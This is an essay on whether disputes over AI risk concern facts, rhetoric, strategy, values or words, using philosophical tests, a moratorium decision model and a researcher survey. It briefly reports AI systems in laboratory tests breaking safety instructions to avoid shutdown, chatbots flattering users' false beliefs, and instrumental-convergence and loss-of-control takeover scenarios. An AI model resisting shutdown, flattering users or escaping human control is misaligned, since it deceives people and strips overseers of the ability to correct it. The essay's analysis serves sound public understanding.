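# Are disagreements about AI risk about facts, rhetoric or strategy?

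## What the parties disagree about and the kinds of disagreement

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, ranging from fraud and discrimination to human extinction. Researchers, companies, campaigners and governments disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, how to talk about them in public and what to do. In practice, these disagreements are mixed together. Two people can argue at length about whether to halt AI development without discovering whether they disagree about the size of the danger, the chances that a halt would work, or only how alarmed to sound.

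### The risks in dispute

The most contested claim concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most versions of it involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Official documents tend to say "loss of control" instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped prepare, uses that phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Some experts think the result could be human extinction, while others find that implausible. The United Nations' *Preliminary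 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool. Much of the worry is that AI could give novices an expert's skill in hacking, fraud or biotechnology. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

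Concentration of power is a different worry, because it can arise even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants. A few firms or governments could end up with abilities that nobody else can match or check. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and warns that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability.

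The same panel's list of present-day harms includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, sexual deepfakes that mostly harm women and children, and chatbot flattery of users' false beliefs, which has been linked to several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. Bias in policing and hiring software is also a present-day harm. The evidence for these harms consists largely of documented cases, whereas the evidence about takeover comes from laboratory experiments, modelling and theory. Only the other three risks are usually discussed as routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

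### Who disputes them

At least five positions recur in the debate about AI risk. The press often describes two sides, but *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for American public radio, describes a range of competing voices.

Some researchers call for a moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR (2025) that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Other researchers share much of the fear but want safety work to continue alongside development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, comes closest to a manifesto for this second group. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately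 slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask for a halt now.

The AI companies warn about the systems they build. Kaste reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a public statement acknowledging the "risk of extinction from AI". According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026.

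Sceptics of extreme risk think the catastrophic scenarios are overblown. The best known is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that gradual development and countermeasures will keep such risks manageable. Critics focused on present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, want regulators to attend to the people AI already hurts. The essay *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports a common complaint in this group that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from those people. The essay also warns against treating the camps as entirely separate, because many people hold combinations of views that fit none of them.

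### Five kinds of disagreement

A *factual disagreement* is a difference in belief about what is true, what will happen or what causes what. LeCun has a factual disagreement with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments the two men made in separate podcast interviews. According to the paper, neither man would accept human extinction and they describe today's AI in much the same way, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

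A *rhetorical disagreement* is about what to emphasise, how confidently to say it and to whom, and the people who disagree may hold the same beliefs. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "feels obligated to open with stories about AI's great potential" in his second essay on slowing AI development. This complaint is rhetorical insofar as it is about the choice of opening. Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts the happy outcome without arguing for it, so a factual disagreement may underlie the rhetorical one.

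A *strategic disagreement* is about which action to take, between people who may agree on the size of the danger. For example, two researchers may fear an AI takeover equally, but one campaigns for a moratorium while the other joins an AI company to work on safety.

A *value disagreement* is a difference over which outcomes are good or bad, or how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that AI has a small chance of killing everyone and is nearly certain to entrench discrimination against minorities, but still rank the two problems differently. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* records the charge that people who worry about extinction care about a harm only when it strikes a majority, which reflects something like this disagreement.

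A *verbal dispute* is an apparent disagreement that disappears once the parties use a word in the same sense. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that everyone claims to support "AI safety" but the term's meaning depends on the speaker. Some use it only for preventing catastrophe, while others also count problems such as a biased hiring system. "Loss of control" can cause the same confusion. Bengio and colleagues separate active scenarios, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive ones, in which people hand over so many decisions that human control declines. A sceptic who means the active kind may call loss of control implausible without contradicting a critic who means the passive kind and says it has already begun.

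The factual kind of disagreement is broader here than in everyday speech because it includes forecasts and causal claims that nobody can look up. Koçak and colleagues sort the premises of an argument into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. The first three are factual because each is right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers. LeCun's reply to the fear of AI-driven persuasion uses all three. He predicts that a manipulative AI will have to talk to its target's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever. He believes the assistant will then block the attack as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs in the past. Historians can check this last claim now, but testing the prediction and the causal belief requires waiting for events or finding indirect evidence, such as experiments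 with present-day assistants.

If people wait for evidence about AI risk, it may arrive too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues and the United Nations panel both call this an evidence dilemma. A claim that is hard to check is still a claim about the world, so a disagreement about it is still factual. Opposing sides rarely disagree about present facts that can be checked, so anyone who counted only those as factual would wrongly conclude that the debate is about values.

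### From belief to public statement

Two people can disagree at any step in the reasoning that leads to a public statement about AI. They start with beliefs about how likely the danger is, how soon it could come and by what route. They weigh those beliefs by their values, add feasibility beliefs (whether a plan such as an international halt is practicable and would work) and arrive at a preferred action. They then decide what to say based on their audience, their job and a guess about what will persuade.

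An invented case shows how much the last step can hide. Four people hold the following views.

| Speaker | Chance of AI takeover | Would an international halt hold? | Preferred action | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Yes | Moratorium | "AI could cause human extinction" |
| B | 30% | No | Safety work inside AI companies | "AI could cause human extinction" |
| C | 2% | No | Safety work inside AI companies | "AI could cause human extinction" |
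| D | 30% | Yes | Moratorium | "AI needs proper safety testing" |

A and B disagree about strategy because they disagree about what is feasible. B and C want the same policy, but their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifteen, which an argument about policy would never reveal. A and D disagree only about what to say, because D expects officials to dismiss talk of extinction. An observer who hears only their statements will wrongly put A, B and C in one camp and D in another, even though D's closest ally is A.

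Real statements have the same defect. Soares and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic all speak of extinction, although he wants to stop their companies' work. The comments beneath *Pacing the Frontier* show that people came to the same text from different starting points. One signatory stresses that the plan works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. Another focuses on future benefits, such as cures for diseases, and a third focuses on AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. When the heads of the big companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat, and their words fit either reading.

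Longer statements help, but only up to a point. Koçak and colleagues studied long interviews and found that speakers often leave their definitions and value judgements unspoken. They also caution that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Each kind of disagreement calls for a different treatment. Koçak and colleagues match disagreements over present facts with data collection, those over definitions with translation, and those over causes with critical tests. A critical test is an observation for which the rival beliefs predict different results. More information does little to resolve disagreements over values, so the useful tools there are negotiation, political settlements that leave part of the question open, and restating a proposal in terms of the other side's moral concerns.

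Responding to a disagreement in the wrong way wastes effort and can do harm. More test results will not persuade someone who already accepts the numbers and thinks the risk is worth taking. Bargaining, in turn, cannot settle a factual dispute. If one side believes that a superintelligence would escape control and the other believes it would not, they can compromise on a regulation, but that will not show which of them is right. Strategic disputes often need evidence too, but about politics rather than computers. For example, whether governments could detect a secret training run is a question for people who study verification.

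Identifying the kind of disagreement can be useful even if the parties never change their minds, because undecided legislators and members of the public can use this to see which question they would have to answer first.

### Rival answers

The view that the disputes are mainly about facts has the most explicit support. Bengio and colleagues trace disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* calls the likelihood of uncontrollable AI "arguably the main difference" between those who worry about extinction and those who concentrate on present harms. It attributes disagreements about urgency, funding, regulation and even the other side's good faith to that difference. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* likewise finds that disputes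 often rest on unstated factual assumptions. If this view is right, people with the same forecasts should mostly favour the same policies.

The disagreement could also be mostly rhetorical. Perhaps most informed people, if pressed in private, would say they want some mixture of progress and caution and would differ only about the proportions, while their public language suggests a choice between full speed and a full stop. If so, their private views should be much closer together than their public ones.

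People who think the disagreement is mainly about strategy can point out that many now agree the danger is serious but still cannot agree on a plan. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who thinks that pressure is irresistible will reject a moratorium that an equally frightened colleague supports. If the disagreement is mainly about strategy, people with similar estimates of the danger should differ widely over policy.

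Besides facts, rhetoric and strategy, the parties may also differ in their values or interests. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from September 2023, describes the debate as partly a contest over power, resources and accountability, in which some speakers seek revenue and others national advantage. If so, speakers' opinions should correlate with who pays them. Even then, a company that profits from talk of extinction may be right about extinction, so exposing its motive doesn't settle the factual question.

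Group loyalty is harder to identify. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes an emerging identity conflict between two communities with separate academic roots, jargon and manners. When people concerned about takeover attended AI ethics conferences and asked bluntly why others dismissed the risk, their hosts felt interrogated and trust suffered. Such loyalty should produce clusters of logically unrelated opinions, so that a stranger could guess someone's view on superintelligence from their view on bias in hiring software.

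## Logical tests for telling the kinds apart

Philosophers have developed several tests for sorting disagreements into kinds. The tests require only two people willing to answer questions about their own views, with no survey or experiment. They can show what the two people would have to settle before they could agree, but not who is right about AI.

### Belief and attitude

The philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *Facts and Values* (1963), distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and these attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Stevenson's example is two men planning to dine together, one of whom wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes.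 In both kinds of disagreement, neither person is content to leave the matter there.

Most serious arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In another of Stevenson's examples, a union says that wages ought to rise and the company says they ought not to. The two sides may also disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits. Their clash of attitudes determines which of these beliefs matter and when the argument stops. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about wages today. The union will drop the subject if the company grants the rise, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. If the company refuses, the argument will go on even if they agree on every figure.

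An argument about a moratorium has the same structure. A new test result matters to the argument only if it could change somebody's stance on the moratorium. If an AI company agreed to stop, campaigners would have no further reason to argue with it, even if the two sides still disagreed about the chance of extinction.

Stevenson also describes two men who disagree about whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. Their disagreement is in belief, even though it is about other people's attitudes, and both of them may want the tax. Likewise, someone who says that governments will never accept a halt to AI development is making a prediction, though listeners often hear it as opposition to a halt.

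Disagreement in belief is factual disagreement. Disagreement in attitude is wider than value disagreement, because it includes being for or against a policy as well as caring about an outcome. People often hold an attitude because of a belief, as in Stevenson's example of a child who stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. Opposition to a moratorium is an attitude, so it could come from different beliefs, different values or both.

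Stevenson thought it unproven that people who shared all their beliefs would also share their attitudes. Differences in temperament, early training or social status might leave two people with different attitudes even if both knew the complete scientific truth. He still recommended assuming, as a working rule, that shared beliefs will lead to shared attitudes, because people who assume this keep looking for the beliefs on which they differ.

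### Banning the contested word

A useful check, before looking for a difference in belief or attitude, is whether the two people are talking about the same thing. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so distinguishing the two meanings ends the dispute.

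Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. The parties stop using the contested word and try to state a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. When the argument is over what something is, Chalmers recommends a variant called the subscript gambit. The parties give each side's definition its own label, such as "freedom-1" and "freedom-2", and check whether they disagree about either one.

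The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is an obvious candidate for Chalmers's test. It refers roughly to AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks, but researchers have never agreed on the details. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also discusses a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. By Chalmers's test, the dispute over that claim was mostly verbal, because both sides largely agreed about what the model had done and argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

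A more recent dispute over the same word was only partly verbal. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes and called the evidence clear. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims redefine the term. To apply the subscript gambit, let AGI-1 mean strong performance across many standard tests and AGI-2 mean reliable, self-directed competence in unfamiliar situations. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accept that current models score well on many tests, so the two sides largely agree about AGI-1.

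AGI-2 leaves a good deal to disagree about. The three authors assert that current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and become unstable when conditions differ slightly from those of a test. They also argue that a model can match human answers without exercising human judgement. In one comparison they cite, models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but when the evidence was thin, the models tended to give confident verdicts while people tended to withhold judgement. Anyone who rejects these claims disagrees with the authors about facts. The claims describe the systems of early 2026, and newer systems can make them false without any change of definition.

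Forecasts of AGI need the same check. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. On his company's published scale, today's best models are "emerging AGI", a step below "competent AGI". Someone who says AGI is already here and someone who says it is five years away may expect the same systems in 2031. They can find out whether they do by asking each other when AI will be able to run a research laboratory without human help.

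"Doom" is worse, because people attach numbers to it. One researcher might put the chance of doom at 20% and another at 2%. When they stop using the word, they might find that they both put the chance of human extinction at 2% and the chance that people survive but AI systems permanently take control at 18%. The first researcher counts permanent AI control as doom and the second does not, so the tenfold gap is verbal. If the second researcher had put the chance of permanent AI control at 1%, a large factual disagreement would have remained. They may also disagree about how bad it would be to live comfortably under permanent AI control, and a single figure for doom hides that disagreement about values.

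Merely verbal agreement is harder to notice than merely verbal disagreement. Chalmers notes that people can accept the same sentence while understanding it in different senses. For example, two researchers who both say "20%" may be estimating the probability of different outcomes, but because their numbers match, they have no reason to check.

Chalmers's test of banning a disputed word works well on "AGI" and "doom" but poorly on the most basic terms of a moral argument. If people who disagree about whether governments ought to halt AI development can't use "ought" or its synonyms, they may be unable to state their dispute at all. Chalmers accepts that moral disputes of this kind can still be real.

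### When the word is worth fighting over

A dispute over a word can also be worth having. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks who have tasted the same chili. One calls it spicy and the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but in their kitchen nobody adds more spice to a dish once the cooks have called it spicy. By arguing about the word, they are deciding whether to add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a dispute, often implicit, about how people should use a word.

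Their example of torture has higher stakes. One speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following a United Nations definition that covers severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or obtain information. Another says it isn't, following a former US Justice Department definition that required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important body function. Their dispute continues even after someone points out that they use different definitions, because they still have to decide which one should govern the treatment of prisoners.

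Chalmers accepts much of this. He himself uses "torture" and the wording of laws and contracts as examples, and he separates verbal disputes that matter from "merely" verbal ones. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Chalmers wants to remove verbal disputes, whereas Plunkett and Sundell think people often conduct real disagreements through them.

The phrase "AI safety" works like "torture". Suppose a government creates a fund for AI safety research, and two groups argue over whether studies of biased hiring software qualify. If they stop using the phrase, they may find that they agree about what the studies involve and could achieve, but still disagree about who should get the money. Plunkett and Sundell separate the topic of an argument from the reason for having it, as when a couple argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car. The two groups are arguing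 about a phrase because they have different priorities, and they would probably get further by arguing about those instead.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, argues that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. It might not be necessary because two people can use "extinction" in the same sense and still disagree about how much present harm is worth accepting to make it less likely.

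Calling a dispute verbal can also be a tactic. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Ending it suits whoever benefits from the way people already use the disputed word. Someone who dismisses an argument as semantics should therefore have to show that no disagreement remains when the argument is restated without that word.

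### A decision model of the moratorium dispute

Once the words are clear, a little arithmetic can separate a disagreement about danger from a disagreement about what to do. Suppose that someone is deciding whether to push for a moratorium. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody pushes. The push succeeds with probability s, and success removes a share r of the risk. The catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the push costs C whether or not it succeeds. The expected benefit is s × r × p × L, so the push is worth its cost when

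p > C / (s × r × L).

Suppose C = 1, L = 100, r = 0.8 and s = 0.25. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. Someone who puts the danger at 10% expects a benefit of 2 for a cost of 1, and someone who puts it at 60% expects a benefit of 12. Both recommend the push, and they could argue over their forecasts without changing either recommendation.

If s falls to 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 125%. No probability can be that high, so the push isn't worthwhile even to someone certain that the catastrophe is coming. Two people who both put the danger at 30% will reach opposite conclusions about the push if one believes s is 25% and the other believes it is 1%. The first expects a benefit of 6 and the second expects 0.24. At a 30% danger, the push breaks even when its chance of success is about 4%.

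The next table shows how the answer changes for people who all put the danger at 30%, with r fixed at 0.8.

| Chance of success (s) | Loss (L) | Cost (C) | Threshold for p | Worth pushing at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 125% | No |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 1.25% | Yes |
| 25% | 100 | 10 | 50% | No |

The first two rows show a disagreement about politics. The third row could describe someone who counts the loss of all future generations as well as the deaths of people alive now. The fourth could describe someone who gives much more weight to patients who would die because a moratorium delayed new medicines. If people in different rows predict the same consequences and disagree only about how much those consequences matter, they disagree about values.

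The share r can even be negative. If a halt in one country moved the work to less careful developers elsewhere, a successful campaign would increase the danger. A person who believed this would oppose the campaign at any level of p, and would oppose it more strongly the more they feared AI.

So far the model compares pushing for a moratorium with doing nothing, but most people who fear AI takeover choose between several ways of preventing it. Suppose the same effort could instead go into safety work at AI companies, which would remove a share q of the risk. The push is better whenever s × r is greater than q. The probability p doesn't affect this comparison, because both options reduce the same risk, although a low enough p would make neither worth the effort. With s = 0.25 and r = 0.8, the push removes 20% of the risk on average, so it beats safety work that would remove 10% and loses to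 safety work that would remove 30%, whether p is 2% or 60%. Two people who are equally afraid of AI takeover can therefore make opposite choices if they estimate s, r or q differently, with one campaigning against an AI company and the other working for it.

Many disagreements that look strategic are therefore factual disagreements about politics and institutions. s depends on whether legislators would vote for a moratorium and rival governments would join it. r depends on whether inspectors could catch violations and whether the moratorium would survive a change of government. These are questions of feasibility, and the record of past treaties is one source of evidence about them.

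However, s depends partly on what the people arguing about it do. If ten organisations each stay out of a campaign because they expect it to fail, their absence may cause the failure. Each organisation's forecast would then be correct, even though the campaign might have succeeded if they had all joined.

### Is every disagreement factual?

Facts alone cannot determine L and C, so the model leaves room for disagreements about values even if many strategic disagreements turn out to be about s and r. For example, two people can agree on how many patients would die during a five-year delay and still disagree about how to weigh those deaths against a small reduction in the chance of extinction. One test is for each person to list all the consequences they expect from a moratorium, with probabilities. If the lists and probabilities match but the recommendations differ, the remaining disagreement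 is about values.

The rule of multiplying probabilities by losses also involves a value judgement. Some people will not support a costly plan with a 1% chance of success, however much is at stake. Others believe that nobody may impose even a small risk of extinction on people who have not consented to it. Someone in either group could accept every number in the model and still reject its conclusion.

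Rhetorical disagreements split in a similar way. Two campaigners may differ on whether talk of extinction makes success more likely, which is a factual disagreement about audiences. A third may refuse to soften the message even if softening it would work, because they think it would be dishonest. Evidence about audiences would not resolve that objection.

A deeper objection is Hilary Putnam's argument that facts and values are too entangled for a sharp line between them, which Faerna (2008) discusses in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*. The word "catastrophe", for example, both describes an event and condemns it. Putnam's argument is a good reason not to classify every sentence as either factual or evaluative, but it is less of a problem for diagnosing a particular dispute. Someone doing that can replace "catastrophe" with a description of who would die and who would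 hold power, then ask the parties whether they expect different events or judge the same events differently.

The critic is still right that factual disagreements are more common than they look. People often call a dispute strategic or moral before comparing their estimates of s and r.

### Swapping probabilities

Anyone can also use the model without doing the arithmetic by asking, "If you held the other side's probability, would you still recommend this?" The answer shows whether the size of the danger is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the dispute.

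Suppose that Anna puts the danger at 30% and the chance of a successful push at 25%, while Ben puts them at 2% and 1%. They agree on the other numbers from the first example, so Anna supports the push and Ben opposes it. With Ben's 2%, Anna's expected benefit would fall to 0.4, below the cost of 1, so she would oppose the push. With Anna's 30%, Ben's expected benefit would be only 0.24, so he would still oppose it. The size of the danger is therefore a crux for Anna but not for Ben, and evidence about it alone could change her position but not his.

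Convincing Ben that the push has a better chance of success would not win his support either, so his objection isn't only political. With Anna's 25% chance of success and his own 2% estimate of the danger, his expected benefit would be 0.4. He would support the push only if he accepted both of her numbers. Anyone who changes one number at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters to him, so the questioner should also ask about combinations of changes.

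If both people would change their recommendations if their view of the danger changed, they should focus on forecasting the danger. If neither would, more research on the danger may not help settle their policy dispute, and they should compare their values and their views on feasibility. Some discussion procedures build on questions like this, and forecasting researchers have measured how much particular cruxes matter.

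People can be wrong about what they would do if they believed something else. Ben also needs to know why Anna's figure is so high before he can say what he would recommend at 30%. Someone who puts the danger at 60% because the technical problem looks unsolvable will expect little from safety work at AI companies, while someone who says 60% because those companies are careless may expect a lot from regulation.

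### Why honest people can go on disagreeing

Suppose Anna and Ben find out exactly where their probabilities differ, exchange arguments and still disagree. A well-known theorem seems to imply that one of them must be irrational or dishonest.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before either receives private information. Each then learns something and arrives at a new probability for some event, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information. Common knowledge requires that both people know the two posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

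The proof divides the possible states of the world into cells, with one division for Anna and one for Ben. Each person learns which of their own cells contains the true state. If their posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states, made up of whole cells for both people, throughout which Anna's posterior is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Since Anna's posterior is q₁ in each of her cells within the set, her probability for the event across the whole set is also q₁. By the same reasoning, Ben's is q₂. Because they share a prior, these two probabilities must be the same, so q₁ equals q₂.

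Aumann illustrates the result with a coin. Anna and Ben both start by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and Anna gets heads while Ben gets tails. Anna then puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and Ben puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The example becomes more realistic if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Three heads and a tail would also lead Anna to 2/3, and three tails and a head would also lead Ben to 1/3. Neither can tell whether the other's number is based on one toss or four, so each may give more weight to their own tosses. According to the theorem, if they keep announcing revised numbers, the numbers will eventually match.

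Econlib's *Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" summarizes the theoretical case* (2015) quotes Cowen and Hanson as saying that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible. They reason that another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, so learning it should remove any difference that comes from having different information. This would mean that two well-informed AI researchers who know each other's estimates and still differ are not being honest with each other or with themselves.

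That conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions, and each of them can fail without anyone lying. The first is that people share a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. But nobody has seen a superintelligence, so there is no record like a series of coin tosses to bring different priors closer together. One person may start from the history of technologies that people learned to control, and another from cases where a more capable group displaced a less capable one.

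Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. Aumann says that people can create it by telling each other their posteriors, provided they trust each other. When the head of an AI company announces a probability of catastrophe, listeners may wonder whether it is a sincere estimate or a bid for attention or regulation. If they doubt the estimate, it doesn't become common knowledge, even if it is sincere.

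Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, in which the event happens in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. Anna learns only that the state is 1 or 2, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Ben learns only that it isn't 4, so he gives the event 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Ben can't rule out state 3, in which Anna would know only that the state was 3 or 4 and couldn't work out his probability. Because he can't be sure that she knows it, the probabilities are not common knowledge and can stay different.

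The theorem also assumes that both people draw the right conclusions from their information. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other do disagree strongly about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. He also reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. Someone with such a bias can be entirely sincere. Either side in the AI debate can suspect the other of it, since an engineer may not want to believe that her work is dangerous, or a campaigner that years of warnings were mistaken.

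When two people continue to disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, the theorem implies that at least one of its assumptions has failed, but not which one. One person may be acting in bad faith by announcing a number they don't believe, but a critic needs separate evidence to show this, such as private messages that contradict the public statement. The theorem applies only to probabilities. Anna and Ben could agree on every estimate of danger and feasibility and still disagree about a moratorium, because one gives more weight to future generations and the other to patients waiting for a cure.

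## What surveys of researchers show

If disputes about AI risk are mainly factual, people with similar forecasts should favour similar policies. A survey can test this by asking respondents for both. Few surveys do so, and the results depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind scepticism about AI risk. "P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

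Field collected common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts and turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement, read a short passage about AI, and then rated the statements again. They also reported how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

Five of the statements formed two clusters, meaning that people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. Field calls these the "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent" views. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

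| Statement | View | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
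| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 78% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first four statements are factual claims, so the two views differ largely over facts. However, the clusters show which opinions go together, not whether researchers fall into two camps. The average answer to the first statement was close to neutral, and answers varied less than they would if the field were split between two extremes, so many respondents must have been somewhere in the middle.

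Field treats the 78% agreement on the last statement as common ground. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The two figures add up to 121%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a person can think that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. The statement that researchers "should be concerned" also doesn't specify how large the danger is or what anyone should do about it.

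The survey also asked when developers should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Answers correlated strongly with views on how serious the risk is. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). The factual account of the dispute predicts this pattern, but the influence could also run the other way, because people who want AGI soon have a motive to believe that the off switch will work.

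### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. A system built to cure diseases and a system built to make money would both achieve more if they stayed on and got more computing power. Either might therefore resist being shut down, even though nobody designed it to. Many arguments for expecting an AI takeover rely on this idea.

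Field writes in the summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about AI safety concepts. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, much of the disagreement about AI risk would be factual, and sceptics could easily reduce it by reading more.

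The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, which means that such knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Even a strong correlation would have several possible explanations. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so concern may cause familiarity. Choice of career could also produce both, because safety researchers often chose their work out of worry and learned the vocabulary by doing it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that alarm comes from not knowing enough engineering.

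The reading passages offer a better test of cause and effect, because Field assigned them at random. Some respondents read a warning by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook. Others read Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, so each passage had around twenty readers. The experiment suggests that reading a short text for five minutes does little to change experts' minds, but it can't show what months of study would do.

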